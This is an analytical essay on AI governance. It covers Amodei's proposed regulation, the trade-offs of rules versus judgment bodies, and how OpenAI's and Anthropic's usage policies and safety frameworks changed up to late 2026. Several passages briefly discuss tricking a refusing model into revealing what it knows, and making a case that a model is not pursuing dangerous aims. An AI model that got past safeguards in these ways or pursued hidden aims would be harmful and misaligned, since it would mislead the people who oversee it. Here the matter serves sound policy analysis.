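- Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
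- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block a release, or even training, if the risk was unacceptable.
- Embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with staff-like access, would check each company's safety practices.
- A "speed limit" would require a wait before a much stronger model could help build the next one.
- An agency would hold back models that reached capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

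The waiting period is almost purely a rule because anyone with the dates can check compliance, though someone must decide which models are "significantly" more capable. The power to block a model depends much more on judgment. Amodei would limit it with a well-defined administrative process "to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Scalia has the same worry about judges who decide case by case. The process would address it by fixing the procedure in advance while leaving the outcome open.

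Amodei suggested a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic adopted 14 days for itself. Task length doubles every 3.6 months, so 14 days is about an eighth of the doubling time, and 60 to 90 days is between half and four-fifths of it. Anthropic can still use the new model for safety and security work during the wait. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). But Amodei also calls Anthropic's voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic could also shorten the wait.

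In September Amodei had also considered a cap on the computing power companies use for research into new capabilities. According to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026), he now prefers capability thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. Thresholds are harder to check than a cap and depend more on the agency's skill, so the proposal relies on the same untested assumption as Schuett and colleagues' plan.

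Amodei would also keep existing liability law, which makes AI companies pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. He writes that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability, a statement Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and strongly agrees with in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A court could then find a developer careless even if it had run every test the rules required. A Senate draft described by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* also pairs a duty of care with a power to block models, but it would override state AI laws, while Amodei wants states to be free to go further in most areas.

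OpenAI's leaders published their own essay on the same day. Parekh reports that they want shared limits on AI capabilities, which developers would raise only as they proved that their safeguards worked, but that they name no government role or means of enforcement. Developers would therefore decide for themselves whether their proof was good enough.

David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises an Axios column. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests that the companies may want regulation to cement their market position and keep out competitors. The worry extends beyond the Trump administration. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supports regulation but warns against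 leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

The charge is easier to assess for particular provisions than for the whole plan. A power to stop training would fall first on Anthropic and its closest rivals, so it seems a poor way to protect them. The definition of a frontier company is more worrying. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that in October Sacks attacked an earlier bill drafted by Anthropic for treating any model above 10²⁵ operations as frontier. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed number will cover more and more start-ups, which can least afford lawyers and auditors. The EU uses the same number, but the Commission can raise it and a developer can argue for an exception. An American law with both features would meet much of Sacks's objection.

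The October draft also had a fixed trigger for blocking a model. The government could do so only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Nobody can measure in advance how many people an unreleased model will kill, so an official would have to estimate it, and the developer could dispute the estimate in court. The phrase in the November essay, "unacceptable risk", doesn't imply the same precision, but it gives a captured or politically motivated agency more freedom.

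### Whether the weaknesses combine too

A company that combines rules with a judgment body could end up with rules that go out of date and a body that gives in to pressure. How much this matters depends on how the company combines them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule alone would let through 20 per cent of dangerous releases and a body alone 30 per cent, and that each would stop 10 per cent of safe releases. If their mistakes are independent, the two simplest ways of combining them give very different results.

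| Arrangement | Dangerous releases that go ahead | Safe releases stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 20% | 10% |
| Body alone | 30% | 10% |
| A release must satisfy both | 6% | 19% |
| The body can grant exceptions to the rule | 44% | 1% |

If a release must satisfy both the fixed rules and the judgment body, a dangerous model gets through only when both fail, but a mistake by either can block a safe one. If the body can instead grant exceptions to the rules, a safe model is blocked only when both err, but a dangerous one needs to get past only one of them. This makes the combination worse at stopping dangerous models than the body would be alone. Developers who fear a catastrophe should therefore be wary of flexible exceptions, even when competent people grant them.

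The 6 per cent figure also depends on the rule and the body making different mistakes. If both rely on the same flawed test, run by the company itself, the body may miss everything the rule misses. Then 20 per cent of dangerous releases go ahead, as they would under the rule alone, and the company has paid for a body that only adds delay. Adding a second source of evidence might therefore help more than adding a second decision-maker.

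A measurement and a judgment can be wrong in different ways, as a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist shows. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) assess it in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so more capable models usually have lower perplexity. Developers would agree not to go below a certain level until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Larsen and colleagues object that a company could get around the limit, for instance by building a very capable model that never uses the letter "Z" and so predicts ordinary text badly. But they consider a number harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case. They would accept such a limit as one component of a wider system, in which a reviewer could notice that a model never uses "Z".

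Combining fixed rules with a judgment body can also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. After a bad release, whoever wrote the rule can blame the body for not using its judgment, and the body can reply that the model passed every test the rule required. Schuett and colleagues list such accountability gaps among the drawbacks of principles, because principles shift some responsibility to the regulated company. A company can reduce the problem by recording who made each decision and whether they were applying the rule or departing from it.

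A policy can require both approvals in some clauses and allow exceptions in others. For example, a company could require customers who work on dangerous viruses to meet a written rule and get reviewers' approval, but let the reviewers grant exceptions for most computer security work.

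## How often acceptable-use policies change, and why

OpenAI publishes a change log at the end of its usage policy, and Anthropic keeps replaced versions of its policy online. Together, these records cover almost six years, though OpenAI's entries are only a sentence or two long and leave out a good deal.

### OpenAI's change log

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) lists 14 revisions.

| Date | What OpenAI changed | Days since the previous entry |
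|---|---|---|
| 26 Feb 2021 | Clarified a ban on tools that generate tweets and Instagram posts | – |
| 12 Mar 2021 | Added detailed case-by-case requirements | 14 |
| 4 Aug 2021 | Added information about generating code | 145 |
| 15 Nov 2021 | Added content guidelines and changed the lists of approved and disallowed uses | 103 |
| 19 Jan 2022 | Simplified the guidelines on copywriting and articles | 65 |
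| 9 Mar 2022 | Reorganised the document around "App Review" | 49 |
| 7 Jun 2022 | Sorted applications into categories, each with its own requirements | 90 |
| 25 Oct 2022 | Let developers launch without waiting for approval | 140 |
| 9 Nov 2022 | Stopped requiring developers to register applications | 15 |
| 15 Feb 2023 | Merged the use-case and content policies, with more detail on high-risk industries | 98 |
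| 10 Jan 2024 | Rewrote the policies to be clearer, with guidance for particular services | 329 |
| 29 Jan 2025 | Clarified what applicable laws prohibit | 385 |
| 29 Oct 2025 | Adopted one set of policies for all products | 273 |
| 21 Oct 2026 | Clarified the limits on training other models, and set out new approval requirements | 357 |

OpenAI revised its acceptable-use policy every 80 days on average until February 2023, and every 336 days on average since then. The average gap grew about fourfold while AI progress sped up. The most recent gap is slightly longer if measured to 20 November 2026, when the newest changes took effect.

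Counting every edit to OpenAI's usage policies page would overstate how often the policy changes. For example, *OpenAI Usage Policies* (2026), from the automated terms-monitoring service ConductAtlas, records a change on 23 May 2026 that affected only the language menu.

The early revisions were frequent partly because OpenAI was still deciding what kind of governance it wanted. Until 25 October 2022, developers had to wait for OpenAI to approve an application before they launched it. Fifteen days after dropping that requirement, and three weeks before releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI dropped registration too and relied instead on automated and manual monitoring for violations. It had replaced a team that reviewed applications one at a time with published rules that it enforced after launch. This change is consistent with Kaplow's argument for using rules as the number of similar cases grows.

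OpenAI has since brought back approval for a small group of customers. Its November 2026 policy requires prior approval for services that give other people direct access to its models, and for any use in national security or law enforcement. OpenAI may also exempt a partner from some restrictions after reviewing the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards. These cases are few and varied, so it makes sense to judge them individually.

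The oldest entry shows how quickly a specific rule can become outdated. In 2021, a tool that wrote tweets looked like a way to flood social media. Many ordinary businesses now draft their posts with AI, and the current policy bans spam, fraud and impersonation without singling out any website. If OpenAI had written the broader ban in 2021, it would still be usable today, but developers would have had to guess whether a tweet generator counted as spam.

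### Anthropic's five versions

Anthropic's record is shorter. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) lists versions that took effect on 15 September 2023, 6 June 2024, 26 June 2024, 15 September 2025 and 12 November 2026. The gaps between them are 265, 20, 446 and 423 days.

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes the revision as yearly, which is roughly right if one ignores the second version of June 2024. A 14-month gap is still long by METR's measure of the length of software tasks that AI can complete. That length would grow about fourfold in 14 months at the older doubling time of seven months, and almost fifteenfold at the latest doubling time.

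Anthropic's policy has grown with each major revision. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) had seven categories of prohibited use for everyone and seven more for businesses. Its *Usage Policy* (2024) had 12 sections of universal prohibitions, the 2025 version had 14, and the 2026 version has 15 and runs to 17 pages. OpenAI has alternated between general and specific rules. It moved to an "outcomes-based approach" in October 2022, added specific guidance for high-risk industries in February 2023 and for particular services in January 2024, and returned to a single general set of policies in 2025. Fon and Parisi's model allows rules to become either more specific or more general when cases multiply and rules age quickly at the same time, so neither company's record is evidence against it.

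Both companies now give customers about a month to prepare. Anthropic published its latest policy 35 days before it took effect, and OpenAI 30 days before. Notice was similar in 2025, when Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* reported Anthropic's changes a month ahead, and a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) printed on 3 October was already dated 29 October. The companies give notice of both tighter and looser rules, so it mainly keeps customers from being surprised.

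### Causes and directions

The companies seldom explain individual changes, so identifying their causes takes some inference. The table lists the main changes whose effect is clear from the published texts or reports about them.

| Took effect | Change | Likely cause | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2022 | OpenAI stops registering applications | Growing number of developers | Looser |
| June 2024 | Anthropic extends a ban on political campaigning from businesses to everyone | US election year | Tighter |
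| Jan 2025 | OpenAI clarifies what laws prohibit | Law | Clearer |
| Sept 2025 | Anthropic adds rules on hacking and AI agents | New capability | Tighter |
| Sept 2025 | Anthropic lifts its general ban on campaigning and lobbying | Probably customer demand | Looser |
| Nov 2026 | Anthropic gathers its rules on deceptive campaigns into one section | Observed misuse | Clearer |
| Nov 2026 | Anthropic drops a ban on personalised voter targeting | Possibly customer demand | Looser |
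| Nov 2026 | Anthropic takes automated news content off its high-risk list | Unclear | Looser |
| Nov 2026 | Anthropic sets controls for machines that its models operate | New capability | Tighter |
| Nov 2026 | OpenAI extends its human-review rule from "decisions" to "actions" | New capability | Tighter |
| Nov 2026 | OpenAI spells out its ban on training rival models | Misuse and commercial interest | Clearer |
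| Nov 2026 | OpenAI requires approval for services that pass on access to its models | Unclear | Tighter |

All three changes that followed from new capabilities tightened the rules. The rules that were loosened mostly concern politics and publishing, where the technology has not obviously become safer. This suggests that technical progress explains only some of the revisions, though the sample is small and another reader might classify a few of the changes differently.

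One of the changes prompted by new capabilities altered only a few words. In October 2025, according to ConductAtlas, OpenAI banned automating "high-stakes decisions" without human review in areas such as housing and medicine. That wording suited a model that scored a loan application and left the rest to a clerk. An AI agent might now fill in the form, submit it and move the money, so the 2026 wording covers "actions", which include transactions and submissions.

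Anthropic wrote its new rules for machines in response to a similar change. If Claude controls equipment that could injure someone, without a person approving each action, a qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also go into a safe state if it loses its connection to Claude. Limits on speed, force or temperature must come from the equipment or a separate controller, so they hold whatever the model does. These rules should go out of date slowly, because they depend on what the machine can do to a person and not on how capable the model is.

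The law is the most likely reason for OpenAI's January 2025 revision, although OpenAI didn't say which laws it meant. Its current policy forbids inferring people's emotions at work or school and predicting crime solely from someone's profile. Both uses closely match ones that the EU's AI Act has banned since 2 February 2025, four days after OpenAI's revision. State laws may also have had some influence. The law firm Baker Donelson observed that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 rules on professional advice fit new laws on AI in health care in California and elsewhere.

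A company may also change a policy to protect its own business. In February, Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's complaint that Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. The laboratories were practising distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic has banned this since 2023 in a single line. OpenAI's 2026 policy devotes a whole section to it, and forbids customers to use its models to write training tasks for a rival model, score its answers or filter its training data. OpenAI explains that distillation can transfer abilities without their safeguards. That is a real safety concern, but the ban also serves OpenAI's commercial interest, since it applies only to models meant as substitutes for its own.

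The companies' own labels are a poor guide to whether a policy has become stricter or looser. Anthropic wrote that most of its 2026 updates "are intended to clarify existing rules", and OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes two of its four changes as clarifications. Even a true clarification can matter to a customer. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Claudes neue Usage Policy* that once a rule is explicit, a client or a company's own lawyers can hold a product team to it. Other changes had little to do with clarity. Anthropic used to act when it learned that a customer had broken the policy, and it may now act when it suspects that a customer may have.

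### Hacking and agents

Anthropic banned hacking and malware from the start. The 2025 revision was mainly about how much of the ban to settle in advance.

Anthropic's June 2024 policy split its rules on hacking between two sections. The section on privacy and identity barred customers from compromising security or gaining unauthorised access to computers, and the section on fraud covered malware. This was probably enough while a model could do little more than write code for a human attacker. As models began to work alone for longer, Anthropic wrote more specific rules. Tech Edition's *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns* reports that the 2025 version dealt with security vulnerabilities, malware and tools for denial-of-service attacks, which knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic.

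Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now has a section of eight prohibitions on compromising computer systems, including one on automated tools that attack many systems at once. The section exempts security work that the system's owner has authorised.

The detail made the rules looser for some customers, stricter for others, and clearer for both groups. A shop might hire a tester to break into its website and report the weaknesses. In 2024 a cautious reviewer could have refused, because the tester was plainly trying to compromise security and the clause had no exception for an owner's consent. The current text permits the work. Another customer might scan strangers' websites for weaknesses without ever using them. Under the 2024 wording, that customer could argue that they had compromised nothing. The current text forbids even discovering a vulnerability without the owner's authorisation.

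But they did not become clear for everybody. Take again the customer who gives an AI agent their bank password to pay their bills, against the bank's terms. The clause on unauthorised access no longer seems to cover this, because it now applies to access gained through "technical attacks or social engineering", and the agent has used neither. But the section on fraud forbids getting around the terms of other platforms or services, and the bank's terms forbid sharing passwords. A reviewer could decide either way, depending on which clause they started from. Hart would have expected this, because the policy had become more detailed without anyone deciding how much a bank's terms should count against its own customer's wishes.

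Anthropic chose a broad rule for agents in general, requiring customers to make sure that any agent they build or deploy complies with the whole policy, including when it uses browsers and other tools. The rule does not limit how long an agent may work or how many steps it may take, so it will not go out of date when agents improve. Customers still have the hard task of knowing what an agent did while it ran unattended.

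### Elections and deceptive campaigns

Anthropic has changed its political rules in every major revision, and not always in the same direction. Three invented requests make the changes easier to follow. A volunteer wants an honest flyer for a local candidate. A campaign wants thousands of honest letters, each adapted to what it knows about the voter. A third customer wants a set of fake local news sites that all praise the same candidate.

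| Version | Flyer | Personalised letters | Fake news sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2023 | Individuals only | Individuals only | No |
| June 2024 | No | No | No |
| Sept 2025 | Yes | No | No |
| Nov 2026 | Yes | Yes, within the privacy rules | No |

Anthropic's 2023 ban on political campaigning and lobbying was in the part of its policy for businesses. In June 2024, five months before a presidential election, Anthropic extended the ban to everyone and forbade promoting any candidate, party, issue or position. In describing its preparations for that election, Anthropic (2024) presented the revision as providing clarity. By September 2025 it had narrowed the ban to uses that deceived people, disrupted democratic processes or targeted voters. In 2026 it removed the blanket rule against personalised targeting.

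The rule that barred even an honest flyer lasted 15 months. It was simple, and reviewers could apply it quickly, but it blocked many harmless requests to stop a few bad ones. Anthropic probably learned something from enforcing it, and may also have become more willing to take the risk.

Anthropic based the new section about deceptive campaigns on misuse it had seen. State media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and invented news sites. The old policy already forbade this, in rules scattered across its sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation, so Anthropic could close these users' accounts without waiting for a new policy. A more novel rule bars customers from planting misleading material in the sources that search engines and AI systems draw on for answers, for example by building several sites that appear to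 confirm each other independently. Gizmodo reports that Google had already made a similar change earlier in 2026, extending its search spam rules to cover attempts to manipulate AI responses.

Journalists disagreed about whether the political rules had become stricter or looser. Shanklin (2026), in *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'*, reported that Anthropic was tightening its election policy ahead of the midterms, while Rijo stressed that campaigns no longer faced a ban on personalised targeting. Both had a point, but about different clauses. But the new text took effect on 12 November, nine days after the midterms, so the 2025 rules governed the whole campaign.

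Figures on misuse give only limited support for any of these revisions. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that requests breaking the election rules made up about 0.002 per cent, or about five conversations. The figures come from Claude's consumer app, whereas an organised influence operation might well build its own software on the model. A low share of requests also does not show that the harm was small, since five conversations could set up five networks of fake sites.

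OpenAI faced the same election with models of similar ability, and it still bans political campaigning and lobbying. The pace of technology does not easily explain this difference. The two companies appear to disagree about how much honest political persuasion an AI company should assist, and new models or better tests will not resolve that disagreement.

### The people and programs behind the text

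Enforcement of a usage policy starts with software. Anthropic's systems may block an output immediately, though the company says a block is not in itself evidence of a violation. Its Safeguards Team also monitors use and can warn customers, limit their use or close their accounts. OpenAI describes a similar mix of monitoring, review and appeals.

Software has to do most of this work because no committee could have increased its caseload tenfold in three weeks, as the 2026 midterms would have required. In October 2026, about 0.51 per cent of American conversations on Claude's app were about elections or voting. On Election Day, the share was more than 5 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

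A classifier alone cannot enforce the rules, because real violations are so rare. Suppose that 20 conversations in every million break the election rules, which is Anthropic's rate, and that a classifier catches 18 of them but also wrongly flags one innocent conversation in a thousand. It will produce about 1,000 false alarms per million conversations, and fewer than 2 per cent of its flags will be correct. A person, or a slower and more careful program, then has to sort the 18 from the 1,000. The classifier's accuracy here is invented, but any plausible figure leads to much the same problem. The change from "learn" to "suspect" matters because the policy's wording would now permit a company to suspend everyone its classifier flagged, and most of those people would be innocent.

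Staff also decide who gets exceptions. Anthropic runs separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, which let approved customers use models with adjusted safeguards. The policy lets each programme set its own eligibility criteria. Many of the policy's rules also require judgment. A qualified person must "meaningfully review" a recommendation on whom to hire or evict, and a customer may not be cruel to Anthropic's models in a way that is "sustained and needless". But an insurer can pay a claim without human review if the decision is wholly favourable to the claimant. This exemption is sensible because it saves reviewers' time for decisions that can hurt someone.

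The dates of published revisions understate how often the working rules change, because many changes happen in enforcement. A company can make a classifier stricter and then more lenient within days without changing its published policy. OpenAI's Safety Reasoner applies internal policies that staff can rewrite at any time, and customers see only the results.

Kevin Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) examined the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 different restrictions. Klyman found that developers alone decide what counts as acceptable and rarely disclose how they enforce those decisions. He also warned that strict enforcement can block researchers' access to the models.

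The current policies support that warning. OpenAI permits "model evaluation and benchmarking" in its section on training but bans "unsolicited safety testing" in its general list. A researcher who measures how often a model gives dangerous advice is doing both. Anthropic forbids customers to bypass its safeguards by instructing a model to produce harmful outputs, unless it has authorised them beforehand. It is hard to study whether those safeguards work without trying to bypass them. A psychologist who ran a thousand hostile conversations with Claude could also be found in breach if the reviewer judged the conversations needless. Researchers whose work is critical of a company have the most reason to worry, because that company decides whether they have broken its rules.

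### Adaptation or weak rules

One can read this record as evidence that written rules cope fairly well with change. The most serious prohibitions have hardly changed. Anthropic has banned sexual material involving children, help with weapons, and malware in every major version, and has mostly changed the wording around them. It responded to agents, model-controlled machines and networks of fake news sites by making the text more precise each time. Customers had a month's notice. On this view, the 15-month ban on political flyers was an experiment with little downside. Anthropic wrote a crude rule in an election year, saw what it blocked and replaced it.

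Sceptics can point out that the rules firmly bind only the customer. OpenAI's *Business Terms* and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) both make the company's usage policies part of the contract. A customer who breaks the rules can lose access, but the company can change rules it finds inconvenient with a month's notice. Schauer's doubt about rules that the same party makes and applies fits this arrangement closely.

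The doubt matters more for some clauses than others. When Anthropic bans customers from writing malware, its interests and the public's mostly coincide, and the power to amend the ban is useful. When a clause costs the company sales, as a ban on political campaigning does, the same power lets the company relax the clause to win those sales. An outsider reading the new text cannot tell whether the company corrected a mistake or wanted more revenue, and both explanations fit the case of the flyers equally well.

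Comparing companies gives a little evidence about why policies change. If facts about the technology drove the revisions, companies with similar models should end up with similar rules. OpenAI and Anthropic do agree on quite a lot, including human review of decisions about jobs and housing, and limits on using their outputs to train other models. But they disagree over campaigning, which suggests that on some questions the text follows the company's preferences. Frequent revision is therefore weak evidence of learning, though customers can still read the text and rely on it until the next version.

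A more detailed change log would make the two readings easier to tell apart. OpenAI's entry for October 2026 uses only three sentences to cover a new section on training, new approval requirements and a wider rule on high-stakes actions. Neither company publishes a list of every clause it removed, with its reason and the number of customers the clause had blocked. With that list, outsiders could check the reasons against the numbers.

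Even a perfect log of policy changes would miss exceptions, because a company can sign a contract that grants one without revising its policy. Since June 2024, Anthropic's policy has let it agree to different restrictions with certain government customers if, "in Anthropic's judgment", the contract and safeguards are adequate. OpenAI now also has case-by-case exceptions for partners. Such contracts can matter more than the published rule, as the disputes over military use have shown.

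## Whether companies keep their rules when keeping them is costly

A company loses little by forbidding its customers to write malware, but it can lose a great deal by halting work on its best model or refusing the Pentagon. Between 2023 and 2026 the leading developers faced both of these larger losses. They seldom broke a written rule outright, because they could change the wording first, and some of the changes were sensible.

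### Telling an update from a retreat

By Salvador's definition, a rule goes out of date when changed circumstances undermine its assumptions. But anyone who promises to halt development assumes from the start that halting will hurt, since nobody needs a promise to do what they would have done anyway. The arrival of the cost therefore doesn't make the promise obsolete. A reader who wants to know whether a company has updated a rule or retreated from it can ask four questions:

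1. When the company made the promise, could it have foreseen the reason it now gives for changing it? The discovery that a test measures the wrong thing is news. The discovery that rivals compete is not.
2. Does the new text protect people against the same danger at least as well?
3. How soon would the old text have cost the company something? A change made a year before any model comes near a threshold deserves more trust than one made in the week of a launch.
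4. Did anybody who stood to gain nothing from the change examine it before it took effect?

A company has retreated if it could have foreseen its reason for changing a rule and the new text protects people less. If the company disputes either point, the timing of the change and the outside scrutiny help settle it.

Retreating from a promise may still be the best decision available. In Kydland and Prescott's example, the government was right to build dams once families were living on the flood plain. Its mistake was saying earlier that it never would. The test shows only whether people who relied on a promise, such as researchers who took a job because of it or legislators who held back a law, got what the company had led them to expect.

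### OpenAI at its own danger level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated the risk from each model as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI promised to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and to develop it further only if that risk was high or lower. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the beta in April 2025, and OpenAI was still applying it in September 2026.

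| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Only at medium risk or below, after safeguards | Allowed at High capability if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm | Less definite |
| Development at the Critical level | Only if safeguards bring the risk down to high | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | Clearer start, easier end |
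| Critical hacking ability | Exploits unknown flaws "across all software projects" | Exploits them in many well-protected critical systems | Stricter |
| Persuasion | One of four tracked dangers | Left to other policies | Looser |
| Outside audits of test results | Promised | Outside tests if OpenAI thinks them warranted and feasible | Looser |
| Rivals that release dangerous models | Not mentioned | OpenAI may lower its own safeguards, on conditions | Looser |

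Fortune (2025) reported that the new version split safety experts, and that OpenAI had earlier ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. The change to the release limit was smaller than this suggests, because the old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards. OpenAI could already have released a model with dangerous knowledge if its safeguards kept that knowledge out of reach. It planned to check this by rerunning its tests of dangerous ability on the safeguarded model, a method it later called flawed. A model that has learned to refuse will score low on such a test, yet someone who tricks it into answering may still get everything it knows. OpenAI could plausibly have discovered this flaw only by trying the method, so replacing it looks like an update. But the replacement is a judgment about whether safeguards are sufficient, which outsiders will find harder to check than a rating.

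The clause on rivals does worse. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them. It must first conclude that doing so would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, then publicly admit it and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are real, but OpenAI had competitors in 2023 and could easily have foreseen that one might be careless. Its account of releasing its most dangerous model so far doesn't rely on the clause.

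OpenAI (2025) gave some warning of the rewrite in a February 2025 progress report. It said it would publish a revised framework later that year, with changes to its thresholds, but did not show the text. When it published the revision, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in biology or hacking, but that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, observed that the company published the framework right before releasing its o3 model.

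Sixteen months later, the promise to halt applied, or nearly did. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in a forthcoming model called Astra. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet new, stricter security controls and let the rest continue. Eleven days later, it disclosed that it had also held up some large training runs. In *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that the model was at the Critical level and judged its safeguards good enough for release. It released Astra on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

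Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on when the duty to halt began. The framework told the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI can argue that the duty never applied, because it did not find Astra to be Critical until 1 September and had specified the safeguards by then. A stricter reader would start from 7 August, because the framework also demands extra safeguards for any model that OpenAI forecasts will reach the Critical level. The framework's detailed examples of safeguards stop at the level below, High, so on that day OpenAI had published no Critical standard, yet it kept developing Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it would slow development until the right safeguards were in place, which is less than the halt described in the framework.

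The dispute is hard to settle because, under this wording, OpenAI can end the halt by specifying a standard that nobody else has to approve.

Even so, the promise changed what OpenAI did. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" to the company's research, and estimates that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing as the work it monitored. The stricter definition of 2025 may have helped too. Under the beta's wording, OpenAI could have argued that Astra did not exploit flaws in *all* software. But the other route to a Critical rating, planning novel attacks on well-protected targets, was the same in both versions.

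Keeping staff was another reason to pause. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left OpenAI without a pause (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). He expected the length of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment.

In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached the Critical level, but it did not finish in time. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the document on 18 August, when Astra was already suspected of having reached that level. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described the framework as in progress. OpenAI therefore considered its rule outdated when its first Critical model arrived,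 but it more or less applied the rule without loosening it first.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outran its safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's report on the latest rewrite. Anthropic's version history (2026) documents the later changes to the policy.

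| Version | Took effect | Main change | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15 Oct 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three | Avoids rushed, poorer tests |
| 2.1 | 31 Mar 2025 | New weapons threshold; AI research threshold split in two | Clarifies when stronger safeguards apply |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | A "minor revision" |
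| 3.0 | 24 Feb 2026 | No more unilateral promise to pause; regular risk reports | Safety depends on all developers |
| 3.1 | 2 Apr 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold | Readers found the wording ambiguous |
| 3.2 | 29 Apr 2026 | New powers for an outside trust | None on the page |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel weapons | Tracks the danger better |

Version 3.4 followed on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Anthropic issued five versions in less than five months of 2026, after three revisions in the previous two and a half years. Its usage policy, which binds customers, changed once in 2026.

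The October 2024 revision began with Anthropic's review of its own conduct, which found that it had finished one set of tests three days late, left some basic techniques out of others, and failed to design one set to give the safety margin it had promised. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models much more dangerous. It then doubled the interval between tests, reasonably arguing that a hurried test can miss an ability that a careful one would find. But with a longer interval, a dangerous ability can also go unnoticed for longer. Anthropic could have hired more testers to improve the tests while keeping the old interval.

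Version 2.2 made a small change, but it fails the test more clearly. Anthropic's third safety level includes a standard for protecting a model's weights, the numbers needed to copy it. The standard already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control from the threats it covered, and the revision excluded sophisticated insiders in general. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied that level of protection for the first time. Dishonest employees were as foreseeable in 2023 as in 2025, yet Anthropic narrowed the standard to cover fewer of them just before it first applied.

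The February 2026 rewrite, version 3.0, mattered much more. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required the company to make a formal case that the model was not pursuing dangerous aims. Anthropic added that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Version 3.0 dealt with two separate problems.

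One reason for the rewrite was the difficulty of measurement. Anthropic admitted in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it could not say in much detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. It now asks for a strong argument that a model is safe, and accepts that developers may disagree about what counts as one. Anthropic learned this from experience and could hardly have known it in 2023, so this part of the rewrite is an update, and it moves from rules towards judgment.

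The other problem was competition. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It therefore divided its policy into plans it expects to carry out regardless of what others do, and recommendations for the whole industry that it "cannot commit to following" alone. It also noted that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

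Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered every laboratory's safety promises worthless. Defenders replied that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including when rivals made no similar promises. Critics answered that the written policy had presented the pause as unconditional, and that Anthropic could have written "only if others do the same" if it had meant that.

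The critics have the stronger case. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also read the old policy as a commitment to pause. Competition was already obvious in 2023, and the new text no longer guarantees a halt at the level where one would matter most. That makes the change a retreat, even if Anthropic is right that pausing while others continue would do harm. That argument is also weaker against a short pause, which a developer with a clear lead could take without falling behind.

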